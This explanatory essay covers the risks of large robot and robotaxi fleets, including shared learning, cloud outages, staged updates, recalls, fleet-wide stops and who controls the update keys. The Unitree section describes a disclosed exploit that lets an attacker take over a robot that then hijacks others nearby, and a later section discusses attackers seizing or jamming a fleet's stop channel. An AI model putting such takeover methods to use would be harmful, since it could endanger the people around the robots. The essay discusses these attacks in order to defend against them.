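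Tesla plans to make shared learning central to Optimus. The 10,000 to 20,000 robots in its internal training programme, the Optimus Academy, will feed what they learn into the next version of a common model. According to Teslarati, Musk explained that Tesla already collects driving data from its vast fleet of cars but doesn't yet have a comparable fleet of Optimus robots.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots pooled their attempts at a task. When one robot failed, the training program looked for moments in other robots' successful attempts that resembled the failure, and trained the shared policy more heavily on those. On a phone-packaging task, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. A fleet that learns this way can correct a weakness in every robot after a few have run into it. But the operators labelled each attempt only as a success or a failure at the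 task. If a robot swung its elbow dangerously wide but still got the phone into the box, the method could teach that movement to every other robot.

A maker could run different policies on different parts of its fleet. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves, for fleets of AI agents, that the risk from a shared model doesn't average out as the fleet grows, and recommends using varied models and keeping groups separate. Running two policies on 50,000 robots each would halve the harm from the worst policy fault, provided the policies didn't share a weakness from the same training data. The maker would also have to test both policies, and evidence about each would accumulate half as fast.

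Remote updates can introduce a new fault into the whole fleet within hours. They often have side effects. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) cites research that about a third of software library releases break something, regardless of whether their version labels indicate compatibility.

A cloud service failure can affect every robot in a fleet at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. Ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the taxis lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were, and that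 other cars then rear-ended several of them. Baidu had still not published the cause when the taxis began to return four months later, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

If Ifeng is right, each taxi did what its designers intended. Stopping may be a reasonable rule for one taxi on a quiet street, but a hundred stopped taxis can do more than a hundred times the harm of one, because other traffic has no way around them. So even the premise that harms add up is doubtful when robots get in each other's way.

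A fleet's robots also share the remote workers who help them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe. A burst of these requests created a backlog that left cars standing in the road. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the cars were blocking others. He adds that such a jam may be hard to clear if the software treats each car as independent instead of as part of a system. The remote experts for 1X's home robot could face the same rush if a power cut darkened thousands of homes.

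A bad batch of parts spreads through a fleet more slowly than a faulty software update, but is harder to fix. If Tesla reaches 20,000 robots a week and a flawed gearbox takes two months to crack, about 170,000 robots will have that gearbox when the first one fails. An update can make those robots move more gently, but someone must still replace the gearboxes. In October 2025 Musk spoke of 10,000 unique items in Optimus and of "rolling changes" to the design after production starts, according to The Motley Fool's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Rolling changes limit how many robots share a flaw, but a maker can find the affected robots only if it records which parts went into each one.

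### The Unitree disclosure

An intruder can choose when robots fail and may be able to switch off their safeguards, so past failure rates are a poor guide to the risk of an attack. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed weaknesses in four Unitree models, the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoids G1 and H1. A nearby attacker could take complete control of a robot, which could then automatically take over others within range. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* calls this the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

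The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped answering them in July. On 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. It also said that its robots work offline by default and promised better management of permissions, according to Pandaily. Working offline protects a robot from attackers on the internet, but not from an infected robot in the same room. It also delays the fixes, because a robot has to connect to download them.

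Unitree handled the next disclosure better. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Olivier Laflamme found further weaknesses in the G1 that could also let an attack spread from robot to robot. Unitree fixed the part on its own servers within about two months and paid him 5,000 dollars, but fixing the flaws inside the robots will take longer. Laflamme tried the attack on only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread in practice.

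Such an infection grows if each infected robot infects more than one other on average, and dies out if the average is below one. A hundred robots in one warehouse could easily exceed that threshold, while robots in separate houses may stay below it. Operators can lower the average by keeping groups of robots on separate networks.

A maker can also give each robot a simple safety controller that limits its speed and force and that nobody can reprogram remotely. The limits would then hold even if an attacker took over the robot. However, if the controller needed a repair, a technician would have to visit every robot.

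### Catching a bad update

Most harmful updates will be honest mistakes, and a staged release, which web companies call canary deployment, can catch many of them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides the process into four steps. The developers freeze the new version against changes, test it, run it under tight limits, and make it permanent only if it meets criteria they set beforehand.

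A web company can test a new version on 1% of its visitors, but a single robot can't split its work this way because it has only one body. Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026), in *ICAN-Deploy*, therefore run the new program in the background first, then let it control the robot for a trial period. They tested the method on a simulated arm, with 100 trial releases and 50 deliberate crashes. The results are good evidence that the software can switch versions cleanly, but they don't measure how well it detects dangerous versions. A fleet owner can also update a few robots and leave the rest unchanged.

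Suppose an update contains a fault that strikes once in 10,000 robot-hours. By the formula behind the rule of three, the probability of seeing it at least once is

P = 1 − e^(−rate × robots × hours)

Suppose an update contains a fault that occurs on average once every 10,000 robot-hours. If the maker first installs the update on 100 robots for 24 hours, the expected number of events is 0.24, and the chance of seeing at least one is 21%. If it then installs the update on 1,000 robots for 72 hours, the expected number rises to 7.2 and the chance of seeing at least one exceeds 99.9%. The first event should come about ten hours into this second stage. If the maker stops the rollout then, the fault will have occurred about once, compared with 240 times in a day if the maker had released the update to 100,000 robots immediately.

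| Fault rate per robot-hour | Seen in 100 robots over 24 hours | Seen in 1,000 robots over 72 hours | Events a day in 100,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 21% | Over 99.9% | 240 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4% | 51% | 24 |
| 1 in a million | 0.2% | 7% | 2.4 |

These stages would probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million robot-hours, even though it would occur more than twice a day across the full fleet. The formula also assumes that faults occur at random. If a fault affects every robot on one day in 10,000, such as a clock error on a particular date, a three-day trial has only a 3 in 10,000 chance of including that day. A trial in tidy warehouses also won't reveal a fault triggered only by something absent from them, such as a Christmas tree.

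Someone must also be willing to stop the release. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* requires an explicit stop condition and explicit authority to apply it. Without them, a manager with a deadline can easily dismiss the first odd fall as bad luck.

Rollback means restoring the previous version. Each robot should keep a copy of that version and switch to it only when sitting or standing securely. Rollback doesn't undo what the robot has already done. If the faulty version put drain cleaner in a low cupboard in 300 homes, the restored version will have no record of it, and someone has to warn the families. An intruder may also be able to block updates, as Makris warned about Unitree's robots, and the owner would then need a way to reset the robot by hand.

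Telemetry is the data that robots send back about themselves, such as motor temperatures, falls and unexpected contacts. Anomaly detection searches these data for unusual patterns, and it works much better across a fleet than on one robot. For example, forty warm knee motors from the same week of production suggest a bad batch, which a single warm motor would not reveal. In the run with 96 robots, a local fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes, or about once in 35 hours for each robot. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 robots would report a fault every 1.3 seconds, so software has to sort the reports before people can use them.

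Owners may not want their robots to send so much data. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the security company Alias Robotics, found Unitree robots sending undisclosed data to servers in China, and said the data could include sound and images. Unitree says its robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the local region. Makers could ease owners' concerns by sending measurements routinely and video only after an incident, with the owner's consent.

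Incident reports from people fill gaps in telemetry, since a robot that doesn't recognise a baby won't record a near miss with one. They are most useful when other companies can read them, because makers that buy the same chips or models may have the same fault. Baidu said nothing about the stoppage in Wuhan, so its competitors didn't know whether their own taxis could stop in the same way.

If a fault has already reached the fleet, the maker has to recall the robots, which for software usually means sending a corrected version. This is much easier if the maker still owns them. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that all 3,791 affected cars received an interim update the same day, because Waymo owns them and didn't have to notify any customers. A company that has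 sold 100,000 humanoids to households would have to find the owners and persuade them to install the update.

### Waymo's freeway fault

Waymo's response to its freeway problems in 2026 is the best recent example of a company using these defences on a large fleet. In April and May, 13 of its cars entered freeway construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that regulators believed all the recalled cars had the defect, as one would expect since they all run the same software.

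Waymo's cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*, but the fix hadn't fully worked. Eight cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could drive, but three days later three more drove into a closed area. Waymo tightened the limits again on 10 and 11 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

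On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It also cited a car that had tried to get round highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its other markets the same day. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

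Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerned police directing traffic by hand. In May a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's signal to stop, lost sight of the officer behind passing vehicles, and driven on into a collision. Waymo had completed the update for that fault on 6 November, according to CNA's *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

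Waymo could take thousands of cars off the freeways within a day and keep them working on city streets. A humanoid operator should likewise be able to stop its robots from climbing stairs or lifting people while they continue other work. Repairing Waymo's fault took far longer than taking the cars off the freeways, and the company still had no final remedy more than six months after the first incidents. Federal investigators are also asking why its cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after the company had announced a fix. Installing an update on every car formally completes a recall, but only further driving can show whether the update fixed the fault.

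California acted on near misses, since the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It could do so because Waymo needs the state's permission to operate and because police and passengers had seen what the cars did. When a humanoid almost drops someone in a bathroom, there are no such witnesses, and the operator usually has no permit that a regulator could revoke.

### Stopping every robot at once

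A fleet-wide stop is a single command that halts every robot. If someone hacks the robots and makes them attack people, nothing else is fast enough. For most other faults, halting the whole fleet instantly may do more harm than the fault itself. It is also difficult to stop even one walking robot without making it fall.

| What the robot is doing | If it freezes at once | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
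| Carrying a pan of hot oil | It holds the oil where someone may knock it | Put the pan down first |
| Climbing stairs | It may fall or block the way | Reach the landing and sit |
| Helping someone out of a bath | The person is trapped or loses support | Lower the person, then call for help |
| Standing in a corridor during a fire | It blocks the escape route | Move to the side |
| Attacking someone under an intruder's control | The attack ends | Freeze at once |

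Suppose 1% of 100,000 robots are in a position where freezing is dangerous, and one in 20 of those injures somebody. Stopping the whole fleet instantly would cause 50 injuries. If the fault in the update above affected the whole fleet and injured someone each time it occurred, it would cause ten injuries an hour, so an instant stop would prevent more injuries than it caused only if the fault would otherwise continue for more than five hours. A graded stop, in which each robot first puts down its load and gets into a stable position, might take ten minutes. The fault would cause fewer than two injuries in that time, and the graded stop would avoid most of the 50 injuries caused by an instant one.

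During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo stopped its fleet in stages, telling its cars to pull over and park and then bringing them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out the danger of hundreds of robotaxis freezing during an earthquake, flood or fire. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has also questioned Waymo's safety statistics, thinks that because the cars mishandled a blackout, regulators should demand proof that they can handle an earthquake, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports. Regulators could reasonably demand the same proof for any humanoid fleet that works in hospitals or care homes, where people may come to depend on the robots.

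Attackers could target the stop channel itself. Someone who seized it could paralyse every robot and demand a ransom, or halt them in the middle of an evacuation. An attacker who wanted the robots to keep moving would try to block the channel instead. Jamming would work against robots that carry on without a signal, but making them stop whenever they lose it would leave them vulnerable to an outage like Wuhan's. A sensible compromise is for a robot that loses contact to finish any task it can't safely abandon and then sit down. China is moving in this direction for cars. According to Ifeng, a mandatory standard awaiting approval requires automated cars to handle a lost connection by themselves instead of relying on remote help. Giving each region its own key would also limit how many robots an attacker could stop with one stolen key.

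Customers may resist using even a well-designed stop. A legal commentary on Mondaq warns that when robots feeding a production line fail, the work that depends on them halts, which can cause missed deliveries and penalties. A manager facing those costs will want to wait for more evidence, so someone who doesn't have to meet the production target should probably have the authority to stop the robots.

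### Who may command the fleet

Anyone who can update every robot can change what every robot does. Public discussion of this power has centred on a remark Musk made on Tesla's earnings call of 22 October 2025. When an investor asked about the obstacles to bringing Optimus to market, Musk discussed the robot's hands and supply chains, then said his main worry was that he might build an "enormous robot army" and then be ousted. He said he wanted "at least a strong influence" over it, though not control.

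Musk was arguing about shares shortly before Tesla's shareholders voted on a pay package for him worth up to a trillion dollars. ISS and Glass Lewis, two firms that advise investors, had recommended rejecting it, partly because of its size and because it would dilute other shareholders' holdings (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *With $1 trillion pay package on the line, Elon Musk blasts influential*). Musk wanted voting power in the mid-twenties percent. Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reports that he interrupted his finance chief at the end of Tesla's earnings call to say this should be "not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane". Shareholders approved the package two weeks later.

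Musk's phrase "robot army" seems in context to mean a very large number of robots, and nothing he said on the call suggests that he planned to use them as soldiers. There is still some reason for alarm, because he spoke of "wielding" the robots and treated influence over them as something that should belong to him personally. A quarter of the votes does not give a shareholder the right to command the robots, but it helps decide who runs the company, and those people decide who holds the keys to the update system. Shareholders can dismiss a reckless chief executive only after a meeting, whereas an update takes hours. They also have little reason to object to harmful uses of the robots that are profitable.

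One remedy is to require two people or organisations to approve any command to the whole fleet. A thief with one stolen key, an angry employee or a chief executive could not then command the fleet alone. But this adds delay and can give false comfort, because two approvers who report to the same boss can fail together, just as two robots running the same software can. A maker could reduce the delay by letting one person order a graded stop or withdraw an ability, while requiring two to restart the fleet, widen a release or freeze every robot at once. Ideally, the second approver would work for a different organisation, such as an insurer or a large customer.

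Logging every command is cheaper and slows nothing down. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests recording the old and new versions, the times and extent of the trial, any alerts, and the reason for a rollback. Investigators could then see who sent an update and which robots ran it, and people who know this may behave better. But a log doesn't prevent anyone from sending a harmful command, and outsiders can't use it if the company under suspicion keeps the only copy and withholds it. Storing a second copy outside the company would largely solve the access problem, although logs from homes would need strict limits on who may read them.

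Outside oversight is the only one of these checks that could restrain the people who control the company. California is keeping Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem, and China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*). Regulators can be slow, though. California imposed its ban only after a second series of incidents, and the ban applies only within the state. Regulators also know less about the software than the maker does. Smith observes that local officials are often among the best informed about driverless cars but have the least power over them, and he wants them involved in emergency planning.

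A government with power over a fleet may also abuse it. Letting a regulator suspend robots is fairly safe, since at worst it could stop useful work, provided the robots stop in stages. It is much more dangerous to let officials direct the robots, because they could use them to search homes or break up a protest. A law could therefore let regulators inspect the logs and order the maker to halt a release or withdraw an ability, without giving them their own key for sending commands to the robots.
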